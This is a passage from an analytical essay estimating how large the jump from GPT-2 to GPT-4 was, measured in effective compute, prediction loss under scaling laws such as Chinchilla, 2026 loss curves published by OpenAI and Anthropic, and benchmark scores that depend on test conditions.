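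They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023, and estimated that at that scale the methods developed since 2012 made training about 3,360 times as efficient. In their smallest runs, the methods they tested made training only about 8 times as efficient. The 3,360 figure is shaky because their largest experiments used less than 10^18 FLOP, but the growing gap between the two designs did appear within the experiments.

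Such a gap can grow even if nobody invents anything new. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that two methods perform equally well at some starting point. As compute C increases from there, the distance between the loss and its floor shrinks in proportion to C^−0.08 for the old method and C^−0.10 for the new one. After 4 OOMs of extra compute, the new method has cut that distance by a factor of 10^0.4. The old method needs 5 OOMs to do the same, since 0.08 × 5 = 0.4, so the multiplier is 10. After 8 OOMs of extra compute for the new method, the multiplier is 100.

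The rate of progress therefore also depends on which old method one compares with. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains ever larger Transformers with mixture of experts and never changes the design. Its efficiency multiplier grows by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, because its models get larger, but stays at 2 compared with ordinary Transformers. Its effective compute therefore grows faster when one measures it against LSTMs.

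The natural baseline for the GPT-2-to-GPT-4 jump is GPT-2's own methods. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs, which accounts for a factor of 352 in the total gain of 3,360 times, doesn't count. Removing it leaves a factor of about 9.5, or 1 OOM. A factor of 3.7 comes from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, and the rest comes from smaller improvements. Gundlach and colleagues left out better training text and better ways of dividing text into tokens because they had only rough estimates for these, of up to 3 times and about 1.7 times respectively. Including both would bring the gain to almost 50 times, or 1.7 OOMs. The calculation assumes that OpenAI adopted all these methods for GPT-4, and the gain from better balance would probably be larger at GPT-4's scale, but the result is still within Aschenbrenner's range of 1 to 2 OOMs.

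### Direct measurements on small models

GPT-2 is now cheap to train, so people can measure progress at that scale by retraining it. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, competitors train a model to a fixed loss as fast as they can on eight H100 chips, starting from the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Between May 2024 and March 2026, they cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

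That is not an efficiency multiplier, because the contest measures time and competitors can also win by getting the chips to do the same operations faster. Much of the gain also came from catching up with existing techniques. In one classification of the 77 records, techniques that competitors took directly from papers and software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, techniques they adapted account for 3.0, and ideas they invented during the contest account for only 1.6.

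Whitfill and Gundlach have each used the speedrun to estimate progress since OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019. Both find that the compute needed has fallen by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year. Over four years, that is a factor of 7 or 8 (almost 0.9 OOMs).

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran a broader test. They took the best publicly known training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on different combinations of the two. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than on loss, because loss depends on the text used. With 10^19 FLOP, newer text gave a 12-fold gain and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that pace, four years would bring a gain of 1.1 OOMs.

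These are the most direct measurements available, and they are well below most estimates from existing models. However, they measure the multiplier for models the size of GPT-2 or smaller, which is how much less compute such a model would need with newer methods. A forecaster needs the multiplier for GPT-4, which is how much more compute the old methods would need to match it. If the best new methods help large models more, the small-scale figure is too low for that purpose. Public experiments also miss any methods OpenAI discovered but did not publish.

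### Adding up the total

In a note, Aschenbrenner explains why he estimates that better methods added 1 to 2 OOMs. At the trend of half an OOM a year, four years of progress gives 2 OOMs. But GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2, and OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in 2022, so he thinks the jump may include closer to two years of progress, or 1 OOM. Adding his range to the growth in raw compute gives a total of 4.3 to 6.0 OOMs, while he states 4.5 to 6.

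Aschenbrenner also tries a check based on prices. OpenAI charged about as much for GPT-4 at launch as it had for GPT-3. The cost of running a model depends roughly on its number of parameters, which would normally have grown a lot. If better methods offset the cost of that growth, they would have supplied about half of the increase in effective compute, similar to the 1.4 to 2.1 orders of magnitude that came from raw compute. He calls this calculation very naive, partly because a company can make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train.

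The table below adds the raw compute, 3.3 to 4.0 OOMs, to the gain from better methods at different yearly rates.

| Yearly gain from better methods | Total jump with two years of gains | Total jump with four years of gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1.65 times (speedrun) | 3.7–4.4 OOMs | 4.2–4.9 OOMs |
| 3 times | 4.3–5.0 OOMs | 5.2–5.9 OOMs |
| 6 times | 4.9–5.6 OOMs | 6.4–7.1 OOMs |
| 10 times | 5.3–6.0 OOMs | 7.3–8.0 OOMs |

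Over four years, gains of 3, 6 and 10 times a year add 1.9, 3.1 and 4.0 OOMs to the raw compute. The totals in the table range from 3.7 OOMs, a factor of about 5,000, to 8.0 OOMs, a factor of 100 million.

The totals at the bottom right are probably too high, because the faster rates come largely from later years. The Llama models behind the estimate of 6 times all came out in 2023 and 2024, and the newsletter's reviewer thinks that progress may have sped up recently. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, so a rate from 2025 or 2026 may not have held in 2020. The guess of 10 times also includes post-training, which Aschenbrenner counts separately as unhobbling, so using it in his sum would count some of the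 same gains twice.

A forecaster can avoid some of this uncertainty by using the same rate of improvement in methods for the original four years and for the future. If compute grows by half an OOM a year, repeating the jump takes about 5.3 to 6.0 years when better methods multiply effective compute by 3 each year, 5.0 to 5.6 years when they multiply it by 6, and 4.9 to 5.3 years when they multiply it by 10. These estimates are close because a faster rate makes the original jump larger but also makes the next one quicker. Mixing rates can give a misleadingly short estimate. Someone who takes Aschenbrenner's total of 4.5 to 6 OOMs but assumes that better methods now bring a tenfold gain each year would expect another jump in three to four years.

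All three consistent answers are longer than the four years it took to get from GPT-2 to GPT-4, because GPT-2 started small and developers can't repeat the quick catch-up that followed. They can still make up for this by spending more, as Aschenbrenner expects.

The same increase in training compute need not produce the same increase in ability. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, used about as much raw training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU. It is well ahead in effective compute, but that estimate depends on comparing the two models' scores and working out how much compute the older methods would have needed to catch up. The gap could be different with another test, or with loss instead of a test.

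## How large is the jump in prediction loss?

Outsiders can't say how far prediction loss fell between GPT-2 and GPT-4, because OpenAI has never published a loss for both models on the same text. They can use a scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs, to estimate how much the extra compute should have lowered the loss. According to the best-known scaling law, 3.3 to 4 OOMs of extra compute, used efficiently, close 69% to 76% of the gap between the loss and its floor. A second increase of the same size would close the same share of the remaining gap, so the loss would fall by much less.

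### Loss and perplexity

Loss is the average of −log p over all the tokens in a text, where p is the probability the model gave each token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 10%, "like" 50% and "chocolate" 2%. The negative natural logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.91, which average to a loss of 2.30. Loss is also called log-perplexity, because perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Here the perplexity is 10, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words each time.

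If a better model gives "chocolate" a probability of 4%, the loss falls by 0.23, to 2.07, and perplexity falls from 10 to 7.9. Another fall of 0.23 in loss would bring perplexity down to 6.3. The two falls in loss are equal, but perplexity drops by 2.1 the first time and 1.6 the second.

The loss would also have fallen by 0.23 if the model had raised the probability of "like" from 50% to 100% and left "chocolate" unchanged. Doubling a token's probability lowers the loss by the same amount whichever token it is. Getting better at placing commas can therefore lower the loss as much as getting better at the decisive steps of proofs, or more, since commas are much more common.

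### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind. People call it the Chinchilla formula, after a model in the paper. The researchers trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Their published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

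E is the floor, which isn't zero because a writer can usually continue a sentence in more than one way. The second term is the loss from the model being too small, and the third is the loss from having too little training text. These two terms make up the reducible loss.

For a model with as many parameters and training tokens as GPT-3, the size term is 0.06 and the text term is 0.25, so the formula gives a loss of 2.00. Most of the reducible loss of 0.31 comes from the shortage of text. A developer with the same compute could have cut the reducible loss to a little under 0.27 by training a smaller model on more text.

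With ten times as much compute, a developer minimizes the formula's loss by using about 2.8 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as many tokens. Since 2.8^0.34 and 3.5^0.28 are both about 1.42, each of the two terms falls to 70% of its previous value. In general, the reducible loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −ab/(a + b), or about −0.154. It falls to 31% of its original value after 3.3 OOMs and to 24% after 4 OOMs.

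The table applies this to the compute estimates for the three models, assuming OpenAI had used all of the compute optimally. The last row repeats the whole increase of about 3.7 OOMs from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^21 (GPT-2) | 0.52 | 2.21 | |
| 3 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 0.27 | 1.96 | 0.25 |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 0.14 | 1.83 | 0.13 |
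| 1.1 × 10^29 | 0.04 | 1.73 | 0.10 |

The first jump lowers the loss by 0.38 and the second by 0.10. The two generational jumps within the first also lower the loss by unequal amounts, although each multiplied compute by about 70. But both large jumps are the same size as ratios, since each leaves 27% of the reducible loss. "Another GPT-2-to-GPT-4 jump" in loss can therefore be a repeatable unit only if it means cutting the reducible loss to about a quarter.

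Using that unit requires knowing the floor, and estimates of the floor have changed. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, recovered much of the original data from a chart in the Chinchilla paper and found that the published constants fit it poorly. The published error margins were also implausibly narrow, since they would have required over 600,000 training runs and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. The replication's own fit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37.

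With these constants, each OOM leaves 66% of the reducible loss instead of 70%, and the original jump leaves 19% to 26%. The first jump then lowers the loss by about 0.30 and the second by about 0.06. These changes are modest, but the new floor matters more when starting from a measured loss. A model with a loss of 1.90 on this text has 0.21 of reducible loss under the old constants and 0.08 under the new ones.

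OpenAI did not use its compute in the best way, either. It trained GPT-3 on too little text for its size and, if the usual compute estimate is right, trained GPT-2 on the same text more than 40 times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that up to four passes are nearly as good as fresh text, but that the value of further repetition eventually falls to zero. The fall in loss from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was therefore probably larger than the table suggests, and some of it came from correcting these inefficiencies, a gain that isn't available to a developer who already uses compute well.

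### The losses OpenAI published

OpenAI reported results for GPT-2 and GPT-3 on two of the same datasets. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues tested GPT-2 on several standard datasets. When Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 a year later, they left out the datasets based on Wikipedia because GPT-3 had trained on all of that text. They kept Penn Treebank, a set of newspaper articles that predates the modern internet, and LAMBADA, in which a model has to predict the last word of a passage from a novel.

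| | GPT-2 perplexity | GPT-3 perplexity | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 35.8 | 20.5 | 0.56 |
| LAMBADA | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.06 |

The gap in prediction loss between GPT-2 and GPT-3 is almost twice as large on LAMBADA as on Penn Treebank. The passages in LAMBADA were chosen so that people could guess the last word only by reading the whole passage, and GPT-3 was much better than GPT-2 at using a long stretch of text. The size of the generational jump therefore depends on the text used to measure it.

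OpenAI published neither figure for GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* compares GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, in bits per word, with the company's forecast. The only other models on that chart are small ones that OpenAI trained to make the forecast. The chart leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3, so it can't complete the table above.

### Why losses on different texts can't be subtracted

GPT-2's and GPT-4's losses are comparable only on the same text, because some texts are more predictable than others. Computer code is full of brackets and repeated names, so a mediocre model can have a lower loss on code than an excellent one has on poetry.

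Loss per token also depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, even when the text is the same. GPT-3's tokenizer used many separate tokens for the spaces that indent lines of code. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, added tokens for whole runs of spaces and could then represent code with about 30% fewer tokens. Suppose a file takes 1,000 tokens with the old tokenizer and 700 with the new one, and that two models, one using each tokenizer, both have a total loss of 700 over the whole file. The first model's loss is 0.70 per token and the second's is 1.00, even though they predict the file equally well.

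Researchers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. They also have to give each model the same amount of preceding text, because the next token is easier to predict after several pages than after one line. GPT-2 could process only 1,024 tokens at a time, while GPT-4 could process at least 8,000.

With those corrections, OpenAI could measure the original jump on any text. Anyone can download GPT-2 and measure its loss, but only OpenAI has GPT-4's base model.

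### OpenAI's curve

In November 2026 OpenAI published part of such a record. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should adopt perplexity as a measure for comparing models and setting shared safety standards. He thinks most of the techniques developers use harness an intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of text.

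Prediction and compression are equivalent because a compression program can use short codes for likely tokens and long codes for unlikely ones. With an ideal code, a token with probability p takes up −log₂ p bits. GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's test was 0.91 per token, or 1.31 bits, so a million tokens of code would fit in about 164 kilobytes. At a loss of 0.76, they would fit in about 137 kilobytes.

The published series covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested all of them on a fixed, held-out set of code from its own codebase. Some of the losses below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report. The last column is e^(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

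| Model | Loss | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | about 0.904 | 40% |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 42% |
| A model that produces new mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |

Pachocki linked levels of loss to what models at each level could do, with new mathematics near the low end. The losses look surprisingly close for such different abilities. A model that writes plausible but unreliable code and one that proves new theorems differ by ten percentage points in how confidently they predict the next token of a program. But much of a program is easy for both models to predict, and the average doesn't show how they do on the few hard tokens.

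The series starts with GPT-3.5, so it covers only the last step of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and by almost twice as much, 0.15, from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76. Whether the second fall is large in ratio terms depends on the loss floor for this code, which is unknown. The next table shows results for three possible floors and converts the fall into efficiently used compute with the original Chinchilla exponent, which may not be right for code.

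| Assumed floor | Reducible loss at 0.91 | Reducible loss at 0.76 | Share left | Equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 84% | 0.5 OOMs |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 63% | 1.3 OOMs |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 29% | 3.5 OOMs |

The later fall is comparable to the whole GPT-2-to-GPT-4 jump if the floor is 0.7, but closer to one small generation if it is 0.5. OpenAI presumably has an estimate of the floor, since it fitted one when it forecast GPT-4's loss, but others can't use the ratio until OpenAI publishes that estimate.

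### Why the curve bends in 2026

Cotra and Denain of METR, which evaluates AI models, got their figure of seven times by fitting two straight lines to OpenAI's series. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A fall as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 takes more than three and a half years at the first rate and about six months at the second.

The estimate of a sevenfold speed-up is uncertain. A straight line fits the early years badly, because the loss dropped by 0.08 between the first two models and then hardly moved. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. According to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026),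 METR now says the speed-up was between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

Even a fourfold speed-up is odd if the Chinchilla formula holds. As the reducible loss shrinks, each OOM of effective compute removes less of it, so loss should fall more slowly over time if compute grows steadily. For loss to fall seven times as fast, effective compute would have to grow by more than 7 OOMs a year, up from the trend of 1 OOM a year that Aschenbrenner cites. It is easier to believe that OpenAI's base models from before 2026 were worse than its compute and methods should have allowed.

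gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, makes this case. The commenter says it is widely known that OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, one of the company's founders, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That is close to where METR's line bends. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements together, and then used the spare compute it had built up in a few quick steps. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but considers this the explanation that any other has to beat.

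If gw is right, the steep part of the curve resembles the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which was also a quick catch-up to what a developer could already afford. Extending 0.156 a year into the future would then be a mistake. A catch-up has to end, so the next few models should help show whether gw is right. There was no sign of an end in November 2026, when the loss of OpenAI's latest internal model was still well below that of GPT-6.2, the best model it had released. Pachocki writes that progress could even speed up, because AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

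Some of the bend might also come from how OpenAI measured the loss. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer and GPT-4o a newer one, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart doesn't correct for the change. If the new tokenizer used 3% fewer tokens for the same code, GPT-4o's uncorrected loss would look about 3% too high, and its real improvement over GPT-4 would be about 0.03 instead of less than 0.01. This could make the flat stretch look flatter than it was, but it couldn't explain a steep fall that began almost two years after GPT-4o came out, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

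The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its set of held-out code is small. But a small sample matters less here than it would in a poll. Every model was tested on the same code, so an unusually easy sample would be easy for all of them.

Ord also objected that recent models train more heavily on code, so a test on code exaggerates how much they have improved in general. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, offers some evidence against this. He measured the loss of the base models behind 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, correcting for differences between tokenizers. He tested them on code, web pages and a mixture of other texts, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses were strongly correlated, and his main results hardly depended on which one he used.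 But none of these models came from OpenAI, which may have shifted its training towards code more than their developers did.

### Anthropic's curve

A second company, Anthropic, provided better evidence on the catch-up explanation when it published its own loss curve two weeks after Pachocki's post. The curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model has a much lower loss than the ones before it.

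METR's researchers compared the two curves and, according to Techkoll, think that Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than at OpenAI. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. That difference would be expected if much of the bend in OpenAI's curve was a recovery from failed runs. Recovery doesn't explain everything, because Anthropic had no flat stretch to recover from and still seems to have sped up.

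Raw compute probably doesn't explain that speed-up. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That is less than five times the central estimate for GPT-4. Under the original Chinchilla formula, five times as much compute, allocated well, would remove only about a fifth of the reducible loss. Better methods and better training text presumably explain most of the speed-up.

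Each company measures loss on its own code, so their loss levels can't be compared. oaoage reports that only the slopes are comparable, but the slopes also depend on the test text. GPT-3's lead over GPT-2 was 0.56 on Penn Treebank and 1.06 on LAMBADA, so for the same progress, a company using a text like LAMBADA would show a slope about twice as steep as one using a text like Penn Treebank. Comparing when each curve bends, and by what factor, is safer than comparing how fast the two companies' losses fall.

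### Should loss be the common measure?

Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they are good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

Loss has advantages for this and for measuring progress generally. Developers don't need to estimate how much more efficient their methods have become, because the effects of better methods, better text and more compute all appear in the same number. A METR researcher who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, prefers to base limits on loss rather than compute for about this reason, since much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Loss also has no equivalent of a perfect benchmark score, because it only gets closer to a floor. Developers can also predict it. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool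 that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

oaoage summarises his three reservations about using loss to set a limit. A limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which might be the more dangerous way to improve a model. A developer could also change its model's loss by altering how it trains the model or formats the test. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every Z in the text a probability of zero, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so its loss is infinite however capable it is.

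Kaplan's other reservation, which matters most for measuring a jump, is that loss describes a model after pretraining and leaves out what reinforcement learning adds afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, so ranking by loss would put it ahead, but o3 scores higher on Anthropic's general capability index, at 149 to GPT-4.5's 137.

This may also be why other measures don't show the 2026 bend. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's index has a break in its trend then. In a short research note, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning before an answer. If OpenAI's earlier models were mostly getting better at that, their test scores could have kept rising while their loss stayed flat. In 2026, more of the improvement may have come from better prediction. The researchers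 offer this only as a possible explanation, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

Loss is still informative about ability. Ivanov accounted for 90% of the variation in his models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index using only their loss and release date. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same text and found that those with the same loss did about equally well on a range of tests (*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, 2024). On some of the harder tests, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, and then began to improve.

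But the researchers found those thresholds only after training the models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, objected to Pachocki's chart on these grounds, saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on its vertical axis. This is a slight overstatement, since OpenAI did forecast GPT-4's programming results, but that forecast covered one narrow kind of task that smaller models could already partly do. Nobody in 2023 predicted from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 that new mathematics would arrive at about 0.76. A forecaster who predicts a further fall of 0.15 today may well be right, but would still have to wait until the model exists to find out what it can do.

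## Can GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 be compared on the same tests?

Hardly any test has published scores for all three models, and where scores exist, researchers tested the models under different conditions. GPT-3 and GPT-4 share many more tests, and GPT-4 nearly always does far better. The size of the gap depends on how hard the questions are, how researchers ask them and how they score the answers. On one test, the gap between these two models is 16 percentage points with one method and 70 with another.

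### Floors and ceilings

A test can't distinguish two models if both get nearly everything wrong (a floor effect) or nearly everything right (a ceiling effect). Even when scores are far from either extreme, the difficulty of the questions affects how large the gap between the models looks. For the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 programming problems from LeetCode, a website where people practise for job interviews.

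| LeetCode problems | GPT-3.5 solved | GPT-4 solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 12 of 41 (29%) | 31 of 41 (76%) | 46 points |
| Medium | 8 of 80 (10%) | 21 of 80 (26%) | 16 points |
| Hard | 0 of 45 (0%) | 3 of 45 (7%) | 7 points |

This jump would look huge on the easy problems alone but might look small on the hard ones alone.

On a multiple-choice test, the floor is the score from guessing. With four options, a model that can answer a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest will score k + (1 − k)/4 on average. It scores 25% if it can answer none of them and 32.5% if it can answer a tenth.

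MMLU, a benchmark with questions in 57 subjects, had a clear floor effect when it came out. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 in four sizes. The three smaller models scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, about the same as guessing. By the researchers' figures, the largest of these three had almost five times as many parameters as the smallest. OpenAI trained every size on the same amount of text, so the largest of the three also used almost five times as much compute as the smallest, but the scores did not reflect these differences. The full GPT-3, with 13 times as many parameters as the largest of the three, scored 43.9%.

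GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, close to the ceiling. Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated that experts would get about 90%. This ceiling affects claims that progress has slowed. When GPT-5 came out in 2025, New Scientist reported that on many benchmarks it had improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. According to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, the journalist named MMLU and HumanEval, a programming test, when asked which benchmarks he meant. GPT-5 could not have matched GPT-4's gain over GPT-3 on either test, and on MMLU it would have needed a score of 128% to do so.

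Models can go from failing most of a benchmark to solving most of it within a few years. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner notes that the best models solved about 5% of MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, when it came out in 2021. The best models solved 50% a year later and over 90% by 2024.

### The scores that exist

The table below gives the main published scores. A dash means that the sources used here have no comparable score.

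| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 63% | 76% or 86% | 79% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 71% | 88% | – |
| WinoGrande (a harder version; chance is 50%) | – | 78% | 88% |
| HellaSwag (how a story continues; chance is 25%) | – | 79% | 95% |
| MMLU (chance is 25%) | 32%, after fine-tuning | 44% | 86% |
| GSM8K (primary-school maths) | – | 12% | 92% |
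| MATH | – | 0% | 39% |
| HumanEval | – | 0% | 67% |

LAMBADA is the only test here that all three models took without special training, but the conditions differed. OpenAI gave GPT-2 no examples, but used a filter to rule out some words that were unlikely to end a passage. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 scored 76% with no examples and 86% with several, because the examples made clear that the answer was a single word. *GPT-Fathom* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3 and GPT-4 with the same one-example prompt, and they scored 54% and 79%. Comparing that GPT-4 score with Brown and colleagues' results instead would put GPT-4 only slightly ahead of GPT-3, or behind it. Three months later, an updated version of GPT-4 scored 88%.

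GPT-2's MMLU score is also hard to compare with the others, because Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on question-answering data before the test, while GPT-3 and GPT-4 saw only five example questions in the prompt. Fine-tuning can raise scores on this test a great deal. UnifiedQA, a model trained specifically to answer questions, scored 43.7% with 3 billion parameters, about the same as GPT-3 with 175 billion. Without fine-tuning, GPT-2 would probably have scored about 25%, since even the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, with over eight times as many parameters, did no better than chance. The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is about 12 points using GPT-2's published score and 19 using the estimate of 25%.

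MATH has a similar problem. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) reports results for GPT-2 after extra training on mathematics, which the researchers couldn't give GPT-3. A 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 scored 3.0% in that paper, while the full model scored 0.0% when Zheng and colleagues tested it. The full model was presumably not worse at mathematics. At scores this low, small changes in the prompt or in how researchers extract the answer can matter more than differences in ability.

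*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems written by hand so that models could not have seen the solutions in training. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test for its problem. The paper's summary says GPT-3 solved 0% of the problems, although the model in the paper's chart had only 12 billion parameters. Zheng and colleagues later confirmed the 0% score for the full GPT-3.

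GPT-3's score of zero partly reflects its training data. GPT-J is far smaller, with 6 billion parameters, but it solved 11.4% of the problems. About 8% of its training text was code.

### The same models, tested differently

The next table compares the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 in the best-known published results with the gap Zheng and colleagues found when they tested both models the same way.

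| Test | Gap in the best-known results | Gap with the same method for both models |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 16 points | 70 points |
| WinoGrande | 10 points | 39 points |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 44 points | 76 points |
| MMLU | 43 points | 49 points |

GPT-4 scored about the same in both sets of results, and the difference comes almost entirely from GPT-3. On HellaSwag, Brown and colleagues counted the ending to which GPT-3 gave the highest probability as its answer. With this method, even random guessing gets about a quarter of the questions right. Zheng and colleagues instead had GPT-3 write out its answer, and it scored 22.8%, slightly worse than guessing. GPT-3 was a base model, so it may well have given the right ending a higher probability than the others but been unable to answer in the required form.

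Zheng and colleagues chose their method because they consider following instructions an important ability to test. That is reasonable, since someone who asks a model a question needs an answer. But it means that much of the 70-point gap comes from post-training, which GPT-4 had and GPT-3 did not. The 16-point gap is closer to a comparison of what the models learned in pretraining.

Prompts can also change GPT-4's score a lot. On GSM8K, GPT-4 solved 46% of the problems when it had to answer immediately and 92% when the examples in the prompt showed the reasoning step by step. On MMLU, the same change lowered its score slightly, from 83.7% to 82.2%. GPT-4 also had an advantage on GSM8K because OpenAI included some of the benchmark's practice problems in GPT-4's training text.

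### How large is the gap on MMLU?

Even when everyone accepts the scores, there is more than one way to measure the gap between two models. GPT-3 scored about 44% on MMLU, GPT-4 about 86%, and o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, 93% according to Epoch AI. In percentage points, the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 (42) is six times the gap between GPT-4 and o3 (7).

One could instead compare the gaps by how many times the error rate halved. GPT-3 got 56% of the questions wrong, GPT-4 14% and o3 7%. The error rate therefore halved twice between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and once between GPT-4 and o3, which makes the first gap only twice as large as the second.

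Another common choice is log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. GPT-3's 44% becomes −0.24, GPT-4's 86% becomes 1.82, and o3's 93% becomes 2.59. The gaps are 2.06 and 0.77, a ratio of 2.7 to 1. Log-odds give more weight to gains near the top, which fits Epoch AI's remark that going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder and more significant than going from 50% to 55%. On this scale, the first gain is almost four times as large as the second.

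Log-odds also have some theoretical basis. Under the Rasch model, if every question on a test were equally hard, the gap between two log-odds would equal the gap in ability. But MMLU's questions range from primary-school to professional level, and the Rasch model doesn't account for guessing.

We can try to correct the scores for guessing. If the models guessed on every question they couldn't answer, then GPT-3 could answer about 25% of the questions, GPT-4 81% and o3 91%. Errors in the answer key would also matter. If the key were wrong for 5% of the questions, a model that is always right would score 95%.

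| How one measures the gap | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to o3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 42 | 7 | 6 to 1 |
| Halvings of the error rate | 2 | 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Log-odds | 2.06 | 0.77 | 2.7 to 1 |
| Log-odds, corrected for guessing | 2.55 | 0.80 | 3.2 to 1 |
| Log-odds, if 5% of the key is wrong | 2.40 | 1.58 | 1.5 to 1 |

The first gap is larger in every row, but even that isn't certain. If the answer key were wrong on the 7% of questions that o3 missed, o3 would have a perfect score on the rest, and the second gap would be infinite. A small flaw in the test can decide the result for a model that scores near 100%, while hardly affecting one in the middle of the range.

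On HumanEval, the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 is infinite in log-odds, because GPT-3 scored 0% and the log-odds of 0% are minus infinity. The gap is 67 percentage points, but it would be the same whether GPT-3 was close to solving its first problem or nowhere near it.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

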